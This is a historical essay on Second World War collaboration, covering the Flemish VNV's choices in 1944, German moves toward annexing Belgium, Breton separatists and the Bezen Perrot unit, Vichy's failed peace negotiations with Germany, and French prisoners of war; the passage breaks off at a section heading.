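Elias wrote after the war that he came home from Salzburg intending to end the collaboration, but that nearly everyone he consulted wanted to keep fighting annexation from within. He no longer expected a complete German victory, so he thought annexation unlikely, but he did not expect a complete defeat either. Thousands of VNV members were too deeply involved to turn back, and if he dissolved the party, many would go over to DeVlag. He also said there was no power outside Germany he could negotiate with.

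He added that he had been following a secret strategy he called the third hypothesis. If the war in the west ended in stalemate, the Germans might leave Belgium without the Allies taking their place. The VNV, together with Romsée's allies in the police and around the king, would then seize power and keep out the left.

De Wever doubts much of this. If Elias needed a strong party for the day the Germans left, it is odd that he offered at Salzburg to dissolve it. De Wever wonders whether Elias secretly hoped Himmler would accept, since Flemings might have forgiven a party that the SS had suppressed. The evidence for the strategy is also thin. Romsée told one historian that Elias's lawyer friend had greatly exaggerated it, and told another writer that he and Elias had never discussed it.

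In 1942 and 1943 Herman Verreydt, who ran the VNV's defence service, drew up plans for a riot force of about 25,000 men. But most of these men belonged to units that the Germans controlled, and the party's own militia was unarmed and losing members. A German security report in mid-1944 estimated that Romsée could rely on 30 percent of the gendarmerie. Even if the Germans had withdrawn peacefully, it is hard to imagine the Allies or the Belgian government in London letting the VNV take over.

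Elias may also have had the option of a deal with the London government. Jan Brans, an editor of the party newspaper, met an agent of that government in Spain in December 1943. By Brans's account, the agent offered lenient punishment if the VNV dissolved itself, withdrew its soldiers and accepted a Belgian state. Brans said he reported the offer to Elias, who remembered only a discussion about how Belgian radio portrayed the party. Brans had acted without a mandate, and no other evidence confirms that the offer was genuine.

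Elias's statements to his officials in April and May 1944 are better evidence of his motives than his postwar writings. He told them that Germany had to win or Europe would fall to "Bolshevik anarchy", but that the VNV could no longer commit itself fully to the German cause. He considered every alternative to collaboration unrealistic. His fear for his followers was probably also real, since the resistance was already shooting VNV members in parts of the country. These reasons are enough to explain why he stayed, whether or not he had a secret plan.

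### The decrees of 1944

Hitler decided in principle on 3 January 1944 to replace the military administration in Belgium with a civilian one, but wanted to defeat the expected Allied invasion first. He went ahead in July even though the Allies were already in Normandy. Historians and reference works have dated the annexation of Flanders to July or to December, partly because they treat several acts as one.

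- On 12 July Hitler told a small group of officials that Germany's unalterable goal was to gain permanent possession of Belgium, preferably as a Flemish and a Walloon Reichsgau. These were instructions for policy and did not annex anything.
- A decree of 13 July turned Belgium and northern France into a Reichskommissariat. Josef Grohé, the Nazi party leader in Cologne, became Reichskommissar on 18 July. The decree changed who governed the country but did not make it part of Germany.
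- On 8 December Ribbentrop recognised Léon Degrelle, the leader of Rex, as head of a Walloon liberation committee. On 15 December he recognised Van de Wiele as head of a Flemish one. By then the Allies had held Brussels for three months.

Hitler had clearly chosen annexation by July 1944, but Germany probably never completed it in law. CegeSoma's reference to Hitler's order to incorporate Flanders best fits the July instructions. Some accounts hold that Germany formally created the two Reichsgaue on those December days. But on 20 December Degrelle told a newspaper that the future of the western states was not yet an issue, because Germany had to win the war first. In January 1945 Van de Wiele was still discussing with the German Foreign Office whether Flanders should become a Reichsgau or a "Reichsmark". Neither man would have had reason to speak this way if Germany had already annexed the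 country.

At the July conference Himmler also said that DeVlag's men would gradually push VNV members out of their administrative posts, so that the VNV could no longer threaten to withdraw its mayors. He expected conscription in Flanders to produce about 40,000 soldiers a year. Grohé hardly had time to begin his work. He spoke to Elias twice about appointing new secretaries-general. By his own account, Elias refused to help unless Germany met the demands he had made at Salzburg. Grohé answered that this was beyond his powers.

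After the retreat, the Germans detained Elias and let Van de Wiele form a Flemish leadership in exile, which only a handful of VNV men joined. Van de Wiele's talks about the status of Flanders ended in January 1945, when the German army withdrew from the Ardennes.

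## Brittany, 1940 to 1944: separatists dropped once Germany dealt with Vichy

The Belgian government had gone into exile, so Germany could favour the Flemings without offending anyone whose cooperation it needed. It could not do the same in Brittany, the peninsula in north-western France where part of the population spoke Breton, a Celtic language. France still had a government, at Vichy, and anything Germany gave Breton separatists would come at that government's expense.

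The separatists also had very little to offer. When war broke out in 1939, their movement had about a hundred active members, according to Carney (2023), in *Le nationalisme breton face à ses fantômes*. The Breton National Party (PNB) took that name in 1931, but its founders had been publishing a paper, *Breiz Atao* ("Brittany for ever"), since just after the First World War. François Debauvais led the party, and its most gifted writer was Olier Mordrel, an architect who admired Nazi Germany and tried to give the PNB a programme modelled on Hitler's. Célestin Lainé, a chemical engineer, preferred direct action, and in 1932 his secret society blew up a Rennes monument to Brittany's union with France.

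### German intelligence and the Bretons before June 1940

In 1934 the Abwehr, German military intelligence, sent a young Prussian named Gerhard von Tevenar to Paris to make contact with France's minorities. Carney (2021), in *Peuples et Frontières*, describes how Tevenar's money kept *Breiz Atao* going. Tevenar also found Debauvais, who was ill, a place in a Black Forest sanatorium, and Debauvais gave him information about French naval installations in return.

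In 1939 Lainé's Abwehr contacts supplied him with propaganda, weapons and explosives for disrupting French mobilisation. Alan Heusaff, who later served under Lainé, put the shipload at two and a half tons, as quoted in Broderick's *The Breton Movement and the German Occupation 1940-44*. War came before the planned rebellion was ready. Mordrel and Debauvais fled to Berlin, where they and a few friends called themselves the Breton government in exile. Germany at first avoided helping them too openly because it still hoped to come to terms with France, but before the armistice it let them broadcast appeals to Breton soldiers to desert. On 7 May 1940 a French military court in Rennes sentenced both men to death in their absence.

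None of the separatists' German contacts could have promised them a state. The Abwehr's minorities section worked to stir up trouble inside other countries and had no say over borders. The Bretons had a more senior supporter in Werner Best, the SS lawyer who later became plenipotentiary in Denmark. In mid-July 1940, shortly before he joined the military administration in Paris, Best wrote a report arguing that Germany could guard the Atlantic from only two positions, Norway and Brittany. He thought an independent Brittany under German protection would also help keep a defeated England dependent on Germany. But Bougeard (2013), in *La Résistance bretonne et les Anglais*, notes that not all German diplomats and officers shared this view.

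Carney rejects the common belief that Germany broke a promise of independence to the Bretons. He argues that neither Hitler nor the men around him had a settled plan for France, and that Brittany was the least of their concerns. The nationalists were therefore hoping for independence that nobody with the power to grant it had endorsed. Still, they had some reason to expect more, because German officers had paid for their newspapers and sent them explosives.

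### Pontivy, July 1940

The leaders returned to Brittany behind the German army, and the Germans soon released some Breton prisoners of war at their request. On 29 June a convoy of nearly a hundred men reached Pontivy, a town of 9,300 people in central Brittany. Several went straight home. Frélaut (2010), in *L'opposition des Pontivyens au «conseil national breton»*, estimates that about thirty stayed in the town's castle for the meeting the nationalists were planning there. A party member also sought help from the young Duke of Rohan, a prisoner in Germany whose family owned the castle, but he flatly refused. There was no mass release of Bretons comparable to that of Flemish conscripts, and Bougeard puts the number of Breton prisoners in Germany at 137,000.

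On the afternoon of 3 July about fifty people gathered in the castle courtyard. Mordrel, Debauvais, Lainé and a fourth leader, Marcel Guieysse, presented themselves as the Breton National Council and issued a declaration calling on Bretons to unite and create a state of their own. They had chosen Pontivy partly for its central location and partly for its monument to a 1790 gathering where Breton delegates had declared their pride in being French citizens. A bomb had damaged the monument in December 1938, turning most of the town against the separatists.

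The declaration stopped short of proclaiming the state, and the Germans did not let the council go any further. Carney writes that they had no intention of granting even autonomy, and that they called the nationalists to order whenever their agitation went too far. Germany never recognised a separate Brittany, although the Wanganui Chronicle's *German Recognition of Brittany* (1940) announced recognition in its headline and The Spectator's *Divide et Impera* (1940) repeated a Swiss report of it, supposedly based on a German communiqué.

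On the evening of 3 July the nationalists paraded through Pontivy to Breton bagpipes. A crowd followed them, jeering and singing the *Marseillaise*. Mordrel later admitted that he and his friends had been appalled.

For the next few weeks the Germans protected the nationalists. An official of the German propaganda service kept in daily contact with the group, which stored weapons and 2,000 litres of petrol in the castle. German censors stopped the Bishop of Vannes from printing another bishop's condemnation of separatism. The Germans jailed a municipal tax collector for shouting "Sales Boches!" (dirty Germans) at the parade, but released him three days later, after witnesses insisted he had only called the marchers "salauds" (bastards). On 14 July the nationalists published 50,000 copies of a new weekly, *L'Heure bretonne*, which printed the declaration and asked readers to set up local committees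 as the basis of the future state.

In late July, during a quarrel over French flags on the monument, the nationalists seized a nineteen-year-old and beat him through the night. The following evening, 29 July, about 2,000 people gathered outside the castle, and some tried to break down the gate with a battering ram. The nationalists opened fire and slightly wounded four people, three of them gendarmes. German soldiers with fixed bayonets then cleared the street.

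The German reaction was contradictory. The Germans dissolved the parish sports club that rented the castle, because its leaders had confronted the separatists. They also requisitioned the castle for an "interpreters' school", the official name for Lainé's group. But when the French prefect offered to clear the castle and arrest the separatists, the German commander in Vannes did not defend them. He asked the prefect to wait and said he would deal with the matter. On 9 August the separatists moved out to a remote manor house.

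### Why Germany preferred Vichy

Frélaut thinks the Germans dropped the idea of a Breton state because they saw how unpopular it was and how little they would gain from it. Carney puts more weight on Vichy, arguing that Germany wanted to humour Pétain's government while keeping the PNB as a way to put pressure on it.

The two explanations are compatible, but German support had already weakened by early August, before Hitler and Pétain met at Montoire on 24 October 1940, so the meeting did not start the change. It probably made the change harder to reverse, since Germany now had a French head of state publicly committed to working with it. The armistice had also given Germany the Breton ports that Best wanted, and Vichy's prefects and police were already running the region. A Breton state would have had to find its own officials in a party with perhaps 500 members.

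The party also could not claim to speak for Bretons. In November 1940 the prefect counted more than 10,000 visitors to the grave of an English serviceman in Brest. Bougeard cites figures showing that 5,620 Bretons joined de Gaulle's Free French before August 1943. They made up 17 percent of the French recruits, although Brittany had less than 6 percent of the French population.

In December 1940 Raymond Delaporte replaced Mordrel as head of the party. Delaporte was a devout Catholic and a careful organiser who had publicly condemned Mordrel's racism in 1937. The Germans nevertheless considered him easier to manage. They wanted a quiet party in Brittany, and Mordrel's sympathy for Nazism did not make up for the trouble he caused.

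Mordrel then spent time in Germany. A document in the digital collections of Ursinus College argues that he should be free to go home if he thought it necessary, and complains that his removal had damaged relations between Germans and Bretons. But Mordrel's German friends were mostly intelligence officers and Celtic scholars, who had far less influence than Quisling's patrons in Berlin.

### What the Germans still gave

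The PNB remained legal in practice, although the French government had dissolved it in 1939. Germany paid about three-quarters of its costs, and *L'Heure bretonne* continued to appear, with regular attacks on Britain and Jews. Under Delaporte, membership seems to have tripled within months to about 1,500. The party held regional congresses and in 1943 presented flags to its uniformed youth troop.

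The Germans expected services in return. Blaudy (2023), in *Le Kommando de Landerneau (17 avril-6 août 1944)*, notes that from the summer of 1940 a party intelligence service with direct links to the Abwehr drew up lists of people hostile to Germany.

Protection from the French police was one of the more valuable things the Germans gave the activists. On 10 August 1940 two of them drove through Pontivy drunk, waving a revolver and threatening to blow up houses. The next day French gendarmes arrested them for stealing a halberd from the Rohan family's castle at Josselin. A German officer soon took them to Rennes, and according to a report from the time, the German army was protecting them.

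Germany was most generous over the Breton language. Guéhenneux (2025) records in *Léon Jasson. Un fantôme ordinaire du mouvement breton* that Roparz Hemon, a linguist and nationalist, ran Breton-language radio programmes from Rennes in full cooperation with the Germans. Per Denez, later a professor of Breton, remembered that it also became possible to print many books in Breton. Broderick thinks much of this was due to the personal enthusiasm of two German professors of Celtic, Leo Weisgerber and Ludwig Mühlhausen. These concessions required little of Germany, and Vichy could tolerate them much more easily than it could a Breton government.

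### What Vichy gave

Some Breton activists hoped for more from Pétain than from Hitler. On 11 July 1940 Pétain announced that governors would head France's great provinces. Yann Fouéré, an official in the interior ministry, took this as a promise to restore Brittany as a province, and imagined himself as its governor. Late that year he sent Vichy a draft statute that would have given Brittany an assembly and its own laws. Vichy ignored it, and in June 1941 created a Breton region with only four of the five historic departments. Fouéré campaigned for his plan in *La Bretagne*, a daily he had launched in 1941 with German support.

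Fouéré got a small part of what he wanted after Jean Quenette became regional prefect in October 1942. Quenette set up a Consultative Committee of Brittany, made up of prominent regionalists, and let Fouéré run a permanent commission to follow up its proposals. Fouéré saw the committee as a revival of the old Breton Estates. Carney thinks Quenette wanted to keep the regionalists quiet by confining them to cultural matters. The committee could complain to the education minister that university authorities were doing too little for the teaching of Breton, but it had no power to make them do more.

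### The Bezen Perrot

Lainé had never given up the idea of a Breton army. He had been training a few followers since the 1930s, partly in imitation of the IRA. *Bezen Perrot* (Leach, 2008) traces the Irish influence on him through to his alliance with Germany. By the autumn of 1943 he had about 150 men at fifteen training centres.

On 11 November 1943 Lainé put a company of his men at the service of Hartmut Pulmer, who ran the SD, the SS security service, in Rennes. Resistance attacks were increasing, and Pulmer needed men who knew the region. A month later a member of the Resistance shot Yann-Vari Perrot, a priest and well-known Breton activist, and on 15 December Lainé's men named themselves the Bezen Perrot, or Perrot Unit, after him. The murder brought in recruits, but the alliance with the SD came before it. Ouest-France (2024) also dates the decision to form the unit to November.

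The Bezen Perrot was very small. Broderick puts its strength at about 80, while Ouest-France reports that only 66 people ever passed through it. *Yannick Botrel, Le Bezen Perrot (1943–1945)*, Roser's 2025 review of a recent book on the unit, puts its peak membership at no more than 100 to 150. The higher figure may include some of Lainé's trainees who never joined the SD company.

Heusaff, a young schoolteacher who became one of its officers, said long afterwards that he had joined to save the Breton language, which he believed would survive only with a Breton state. "We were prepared to co-operate with the devil himself", he told Welsh television in 1989, if that would get rid of the French. Lainé told his men that, whatever happened to Germany, history would record that Bretons had fought for Brittany against France. In 1993 Heusaff told Broderick that the arrangement had been a kind of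 exchange, in which the Germans helped to promote Breton and the Bretons helped the Germans militarily.

The Germans had made no commitment about Brittany's future. In May 1944 Mühlhausen, by then working for the SD, reported on discussions about recruiting more Bretons for the French Waffen-SS. He wrote that Germany could make the Bretons no promises, either of a special political status or of protection for their culture against France, and he doubted that recruiting could succeed without some such incentive. The Flemish Legion's recruits, by contrast, had been given a written agreement, although the SS broke it.

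The unit's members guarded German installations, arrested Jews and hunted the Resistance. Before dawn on 7 February 1944 they helped the SD seize 37 people in several villages. The Germans deported 12 of them. From the end of March the unit's members wore Waffen-SS uniform. They interrogated and tortured prisoners, and that summer they took part in mass shootings. One captured member told his interrogators that the unit had killed people without trial by shooting them in the back of the neck with a pistol.

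Heusaff's widow later claimed that the men had agreed to serve only in Brittany and had kept to this. But in August 1944 they retreated east with the Germans, and Broderick lists the shooting of 49 prisoners at Créney, in Champagne, among the operations they supported. By December the remaining members were in Tübingen, in south-western Germany, where the SS made Lainé a second lieutenant. The unit broke up there the following April, and Lainé later escaped to Ireland.

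## Vichy's search for a peace settlement, 1940 to 1942

The Vichy government spent more than two years trying to replace the armistice of 22 June 1940 with a peace treaty, or at least to soften the armistice's terms.

### The armistice

Neither side expected the armistice to last long. Four days before the signing, General Keitel told some sceptical Italian officers that the war with Britain would also be over within four weeks. Marshal Pétain and General Maxime Weygand, the French commander-in-chief, also thought Britain would soon have to give up. These details come from *Deutschland und Frankreich im Zweiten Weltkrieg 1940–1944* (Böhme, 1966), a history by the former chief of staff of the German Armistice Commission. He knew the negotiations at first hand, though he tends to portray the German military as sensible men whom Hitler and Ribbentrop overruled.

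The armistice's open-ended terms were easier to accept if peace was only weeks away. Under the text printed by the World War II Database, Germany could cancel the armistice at any time if France failed to meet its obligations. France had to pay for the upkeep of the German troops on its soil, but the armistice named no sum. Germany later imposed a charge of 20 million Reichsmarks (400 million francs) a day by ultimatum, far more than the troops cost. The demarcation line between the occupied north and west and the unoccupied south gave Germany another means of pressure. The Germans cited military security for restricting travel across it, but they could hurt the whole French economy by holding up goods there.

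France kept a good deal, however. Pétain's ministers had decided in advance not to surrender the fleet or accept the occupation of the colonies. Hitler demanded neither, because he feared that the ships and the empire would otherwise join Britain. Germany promised not to use the French fleet in the war, except to guard the coast and sweep mines, and not to claim it in the peace settlement. Keitel let France keep its warplanes in storage but refused any other change to the draft terms, though he gave several reassurances about how Germany would apply them. France could also keep an army of 100,000 men, the number the Treaty of Versailles had allowed Germany.

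Vichy never got a better agreement from Germany, and it got this one before it had begun to collaborate.

On 3 July 1940 the British navy, which did not trust Hitler's promise about the fleet, attacked a French squadron at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria and killed about 1,300 sailors. Hitler then let France suspend the disarming of its ships. On 15 July he asked for air bases in French Morocco in return, although the armistice did not entitle him to them. Pétain replied that this would require new political negotiations, and Hitler dropped the matter.

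### Alsace and Lorraine

Nobody mentioned Alsace-Lorraine during the armistice talks. Hitler had already decided to take back Alsace and the Moselle department of Lorraine, which Germany had held from 1871 to 1918. In mid-June he put two Nazi party leaders from neighbouring German regions in charge, Robert Wagner in Alsace and Josef Bürckel in Lorraine. On 24 July Germany moved its customs border to the frontier of 1914. It published no act of annexation, but from then on it treated the area as German.

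Vichy protested several times, rightly, that this violated the armistice. Böhme thinks the government had resigned itself to losing the provinces and so never made them a decisive issue.

When Vichy was seeking a peace treaty, Hitler had not decided where France's new border would run. In the summer of 1940 his interior ministry drew up a plan for a border from the mouth of the Somme past Verdun and Dijon to Geneva, with German settlers replacing the French who lived on the German side. Hitler never committed himself to the plan, but he did forbid refugees to return to the area. The ban had broken down by 1941 because the coal mines and the harvest needed workers. Hitler also left the two northernmost departments under the German generals in Brussels so that he could later attach them to Flanders.

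### Montoire, October 1940

Vichy's leaders disagreed about what to offer Germany. Weygand saw the armistice as a pause before France resumed the war, and wanted to concede nothing beyond its terms. Pierre Laval, Pétain's deputy, was sure that Germany would win and wanted France to join its side early, because he feared that Britain and Germany might otherwise make peace at France's expense. Pétain preferred to wait and see who was winning.

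Events in Africa increased Germany's interest in France. At the end of August most of French Equatorial Africa went over to de Gaulle. In September the Vichy garrison at Dakar, in West Africa, drove off a British and Free French attack. The German navy and the high command's operations staff began to argue for bringing France into the war against Britain, and accepted that Germany would have to offer better peace terms in return. Hitler wanted the African bases but was reluctant to make concessions to France for them.

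Hitler met Laval on 22 October, and two days later he received Pétain and Laval in his train at Montoire, north of Tours. According to DBNL's *Pétain houdt de boot af*, a Dutch chronicle of the period, Hitler asked France to use its African troops and its submarines against the British. He said France would have to pay reparations but could share in the spoils once Britain was beaten. Pétain said his country was exhausted, asked for the prisoners of war to come home, and agreed to cooperate in principle. In Böhme's version, the talks hardly touched on military cooperation. The French had promised to defend their colonies and hoped that Hitler would guarantee the empire in return, but he did not.

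Hitler could hardly have done so, because in June he had told Mussolini that he would support Italy's claims to Nice, Corsica, Tunisia, part of Algeria and French Somaliland. He repeated this assurance in Florence on 28 October, four days after Montoire.

France and Germany signed nothing at Montoire. According to a minister's account in the House of Commons (Hansard, 20 November 1940), Vichy's communiqué described a general discussion, in particular of how to reconstruct peace. The two sides agreed only that their foreign ministers would continue the talks, and Ribbentrop then repeatedly made excuses not to meet Laval. When Pétain made his broadcast on collaboration in October 1940, he therefore had no written German commitment beyond the armistice.

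Pétain was also exploring an arrangement with Britain. While he was at Montoire, a French professor named Louis Rougier was in London, more or less on his behalf, discussing a looser blockade and an end to attacks on the French colonies.

### The Lorraine expulsions and Laval's fall

After Montoire, Vichy asked for lower occupation costs, easier travel across the demarcation line, the return of the two northern departments to the military command in Paris, and permission to move its government to the capital. It got none of these. Within days Bürckel announced that about 100,000 French-speaking Lorrainers would have to leave at once for the unoccupied zone. Vichy protested, and Abetz and the German army in France tried to stop or at least soften the expulsions, but Hitler sided with Bürckel.

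Military talks continued on 29 November and 10 December, when General Walter Warlimont of the German high command met Laval, the war minister Charles Huntziger and the navy minister, Admiral François Darlan, at the embassy in Paris. The French said they were willing to retake Equatorial Africa, and even considered attacking British colonies in West Africa. Laval warned that the French public would accept such risks only if it saw some political return. Ribbentrop had not authorized Abetz to offer one, so Abetz could only promise to pass the requests on to Berlin.

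On the day of the second meeting, Hitler signed the directive for Operation Attila, a plan to seize unoccupied France if France's African colonies defected. He suspected Weygand, Pétain's representative in Africa, of working for the British. According to Krautkrämer (1982), officials in Washington understood better than Hitler that Weygand's main job was to keep North Africa under Vichy's control, which meant keeping out both the Axis and de Gaulle.

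On 13 December Pétain dismissed Laval and had him confined to his country house. Other ministers disliked Laval's policy and resented the way he dealt with Abetz behind their backs. Hitler took the dismissal as a personal insult, especially since he had just arranged to return the remains of Napoleon's son to Paris as a gesture of generosity. Abetz drove to Vichy with an escort of armoured cars to demand Laval's reinstatement. He left with Laval, who was free but still out of office, and secured the appointment of one of Laval's associates as Vichy's representative in Paris.

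In early February 1941 Hitler ordered Abetz to stop pressing for Laval's return. He no longer wanted cooperation with France and told German negotiators to treat the armistice as the only basis for relations. Darlan, who became Pétain's deputy on 9 February, accepted German arms orders for French factories and let German inspectors replace Italian ones in Morocco, but got almost nothing in return. On 4 April several younger members of his government sent Abetz a detailed plan for France's place in Hitler's Europe, but Hitler never answered it.

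### The Paris Protocols, May 1941

Hitler became willing to negotiate only when he needed something. At the end of April 1941 a revolt broke out against Iraq's pro-British government. Germany could help the rebels only by air, which meant landing in French-ruled Syria. On 6 May Darlan agreed to open a Syrian airfield and to send the rebels French weapons stored under the armistice. The Germans offered to reduce the occupation costs to 15 million Reichsmarks a day, ease traffic across the demarcation line and free prisoners who had also fought in the First World War. *Vichy Agreement with Nazis*, a press report of 8 May in Papers Past, quotes a semi-official Vichy spokesman who explained these concessions as a reward for France's faithful observance of the armistice.

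Hitler received Darlan at his mountain house on 11 and 12 May. He was colder than he had been at Montoire, and threatened to carve up France if it turned against him. He said France could expect a lenient peace if it helped Germany, and that he would reward valuable concessions case by case, but he no longer talked about an alliance. Darlan was still satisfied. On 23 May he told the French in a radio address, *Vice Premier Darlan's Broadcast to the French People* (1941), that Hitler had not asked for the fleet, for colonial territory or for a declaration of war. By then Darlan was negotiating with Warlimont over the use of two African ports, which could easily have led to war with Britain.

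Darlan, Abetz and Warlimont signed the resulting agreements, the Paris Protocols, on 27 and 28 May. One put the help for Iraq in writing. Another let Germany supply its army in Libya through the Tunisian port of Bizerte. The third gave German submarines and merchant ships a base at Dakar, which German warships and aircraft could also use later.

Defense Media Network's *The failure of collaboration* lists Germany's concessions as lower occupation costs, easier travel between the zones and the return from prison camps of 6,800 skilled workers, whom other accounts call experts. In Böhme's chronology, however, Germany had already offered the lower costs and easier travel on 6 May, in return for the help in Syria. For Bizerte and Dakar, it mainly added permission for France to strengthen its own forces in Africa, which also suited Germany.

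The foreign ministry's legal adviser, the law professor Jules Basdevant, resigned the day after the signing ended. In his letter to Pétain, he wrote that he had agreed the previous October to stay at Vichy because he thought the armistice and international law set limits.

| Term | Owed by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Landing rights in Syria for German aircraft | France | Carried out from May 1941. The revolt in Iraq collapsed at the end of the month |
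| Weapons from Syrian depots for the Iraqi rebels | France | Deliveries began in May 1941, before the signing |
| Supplies for the German army in Libya through Bizerte | France | Never carried out as agreed. In the second half of 1941 France sold Germany guns, vehicles, food and fuel from its North African stocks |
| A German base at Dakar | France | Never carried out |
| Occupation costs cut from 20 to 15 million Reichsmarks a day | Germany | Cut in May 1941, then raised above the old level after November 1942 |
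| Return of about 6,800 specialist prisoners | Germany | General Alphonse Juin was free by July 1941, but it is uncertain how many others went home |
| Easier traffic across the demarcation line | Germany | Some easing from May 1941, though the occupation became harsher again that summer. Germany lifted most controls in March 1943, when it held both sides of the line |
| Stronger French forces in the colonies | Germany | Germany helped move reinforcements towards Syria in June and July 1941, then returned to the strict armistice terms |
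| Political and economic concessions to justify a possible war with Britain | Germany | None. Hitler rejected Darlan's demands in July 1941 |

Vichy lost Syria and Lebanon because of the part it carried out. British and Free French troops invaded Syria on 8 June and had taken both territories by 14 July. France had in effect traded them for a reduction in its occupation bill. Papers Past's *New Agreement*, a wartime press report, gives that reduction as 100 million francs a day.

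### Darlan's demands

The last row of the table refers to a supplementary protocol that Darlan insisted on before he would sign. Under it, the operations in West and Equatorial Africa depended on Germany first granting concessions that would allow the French government to justify a war with Britain to its own people. The protocol did not specify these concessions. Krautkrämer, as quoted in Ray (2000), *Annäherung an Frankreich im Dienste Hitlers?*, a study of Abetz, observes that this gave France unlimited room for new demands, up to the abolition of the armistice.

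Darlan seems to have meant the condition seriously when he signed. But on 2 June Weygand came to Vichy and refused to allow either the Tunisian supply route or the Dakar base while he was responsible for French Africa. Darlan wavered and began to use the supplementary protocol to delay. On 7 June he gave Abetz a list of political demands that amounted to much of a peace treaty. Weygand returned to Africa reassured, certain that the Germans would never accept them.

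In public Darlan asked for less. The Otago Daily Times' *Darlan's Policy* (1941) reported him as saying that a definite peace remained difficult but that France had to negotiate if it wanted to modify the armistice. But in a second note, sent on 14 July, the day Syria fell, he explicitly asked for preliminary peace treaties with Germany and Italy.

By then Germany had invaded the Soviet Union. Darlan thought this made French help more valuable, since so many German troops were tied down in the east. Hitler expected to defeat the Soviet Union within weeks and Britain soon after, so he saw no reason to make concessions to France. He had Abetz send an evasive reply. Neither government ever ratified the Protocols.

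Ray writes that both Vichy and Berlin rejected the Protocols straight away. Böhme's account suggests that Vichy turned against them first, since Weygand had refused and Darlan had begun to stall before Hitler turned him down. The German high command was still holding technical talks about the Tunisian route in July. But Hitler would not have made the concessions Darlan wanted, so the Protocols probably had little chance even if Weygand had accepted them.

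### Weygand's dismissal and the meeting with Göring

The French made one more large concession. On 12 November 1941 Pétain complained to Abetz about the harshness of the occupation, and Abetz told him plainly that it would not ease until Weygand was gone. Pétain recalled Weygand six days later.

On 1 December 1941 Pétain and Darlan met Göring at Saint-Florentin in Burgundy to find out what Germany would give them in return. Ribbentrop stayed away. Göring wanted the supply route through Tunisia, which had become urgent because a British offensive was pushing the German army back in Libya. The French repeated their objections. Pétain had brought a long memorandum of grievances and requests, but Göring refused to take it.

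Later that month Göring asked General Juin, Weygand's military successor, whether France would fight beside the Germans if the British drove them into Tunisia. Vichy agreed in principle, provided that Germany revised the armistice. Neither Hitler nor Mussolini would accept this, and the front in Libya soon stabilised.

Laval returned to power on 18 April 1942, this time as head of government, although Hitler had not wanted him back. In March Göring had advised Laval not to take office, on the grounds that there was no longer any basis for cooperation. Hitler changed his mind after learning that US President Franklin Roosevelt had threatened to break off relations with France if Laval returned, because he did not want to appear to give way to Roosevelt. Laval's return brought no new German offer, and he went on to bargain mainly over workers and prisoners of war.

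### The occupation of the south, November 1942

American and British troops landed in Morocco and Algeria on 8 November 1942. Darlan, who happened to be in Algiers, soon came to terms with them. On 11 November German troops crossed the demarcation line, using a version of the plan that Hitler had approved in December 1940. Vichy's small army did not resist, and the Germans soon disbanded it. On 27 November German troops entered the naval base at Toulon to seize the French fleet, despite Germany's pledge in the armistice, but the crews sank their own ships.

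Within three weeks Vichy had lost almost everything that had given it bargaining power. Germany kept Pétain and Laval in office because it still needed their civil servants and police. It also raised the daily occupation payment from 300 million to 500 million francs, well above the sum originally set. *Civilian Agency Records*, a guide to American government archives, estimates that by 1943 the occupation was consuming at least 55 percent of French government revenue and Germany was taking 40 percent of the country's industrial output.

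### A partnership Hitler did not want

Working from German records, the historians Eberhard Jäckel and Robert Paxton overturned much of the postwar argument by Vichy's defenders that Pétain had acted as a shield, giving way to German demands only as far as he had to. In *Frankreich in Hitlers Europa* (1966), Jäckel showed that Hitler never seriously intended to make France a partner and wanted chiefly to keep it quiet and exploit it. In *Vichy France* (1972), Paxton argued that collaboration was a French proposal, which Hitler eventually rejected.

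The record from 1940 to 1942 mostly supports them. The French pressed for talks after Montoire, wrote the plan of April 1941 and asked for a peace treaty that July, while Hitler ignored them unless he needed something from them. But Pétain was more evasive than Laval or Darlan. He sent Rougier to London, dismissed Laval and let Weygand block the Protocols. The German navy and high command wanted French help and were willing to offer something in return, but they could not persuade Hitler.

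Abetz made the French more hopeful than they had reason to be. He had spent years before the war promoting Franco-German friendship, and he wanted France to enter the war as Germany's ally. In January 1942, after talking with Hitler, he told Jacques Benoist-Méchin, the French state secretary for relations with Germany, that Hitler was ready to offer astonishingly good peace terms if France joined him until the end of the conflict.

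Hitler had apparently made no such offer. Böhme says Abetz read too much into what Hitler had told him, out of wishful thinking. Ray, following Jäckel, thinks Abetz probably invented the offer to get a French promise that he could use to tempt Berlin. Ray's explanation is more convincing, because Abetz was very guarded when he described the episode to his own government, and he would have had no reason to be if he had believed the offer came from Hitler.

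Abetz was eager for an alliance, but he did not protect the French. In December 1941 he argued against Hitler's order to shoot a hundred French hostages for every German killed, saying it would ruin relations for generations. He proposed blaming the attacks on Jews and supposed Allied agents instead, even where this was plainly false.

After the Allied landings, Ribbentrop recalled Abetz to Germany for a year. Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior official in the Foreign Office, noted in December 1942 that Berlin was looking for someone to blame for North Africa and had settled partly on Abetz "and his collaboration ideas".

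## French prisoners of war and the exchange of workers for prisoners, 1940 to 1945

Vichy never got a peace treaty, but it did get some of its soldiers back. Germany had captured about 1.8 million of them in May and June 1940, roughly a tenth of the adult men in France. *Le retour des prisonniers de guerre en 1945*, a page on the French government history site Chemins de mémoire, estimates that the Germans took 1.6 million of these prisoners to Germany and that about a million were still there in 1945.

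### What the prisoners were worth to Germany

The armistice let Germany keep its French prisoners until peace was concluded, which Pétain's government expected within weeks. It also required France to hand over its German prisoners at once, so Vichy had none to exchange.

As the war went on, the prisoners became too useful for Germany to give up. Berger (2003), in *L'exploitation de la main d'œuvre française dans l'industrie sidérurgique allemande*, finds that about 200,000 French and British prisoners were working in early July 1940, and a million by the end of October. Foreigners, most of whom worked on farms, then made up a tenth of Germany's workforce, and about half of them were French. Prisoners were also cheap, since most of their wages went to the German army and each man kept only 70 pfennigs a day.

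The Geneva Convention of 1929 allowed captors to put ordinary soldiers to work, but not in arms production. Germany ignored this restriction when it needed to. Woehrle (2018), in *Les prisonniers de guerre français dans l'industrie de guerre du Reich (1940-1945)*, follows 714 French prisoners who worked in the ball-bearing industry at Schweinfurt, which was essential to German arms production.

The prisoners were also hostages. About half of them were married, and Vichy badly wanted to be the government that brought them home. Georges Scapini, Pétain's negotiator, first argued that a mass release would win the French public over to collaboration. He gave up the idea after talking to Abetz and Hermann Reinecke, a general in the German high command, and concluded that Germany meant to use the prisoners as a bargaining chip and would never release them all.

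### The agreement of 16 November 1940

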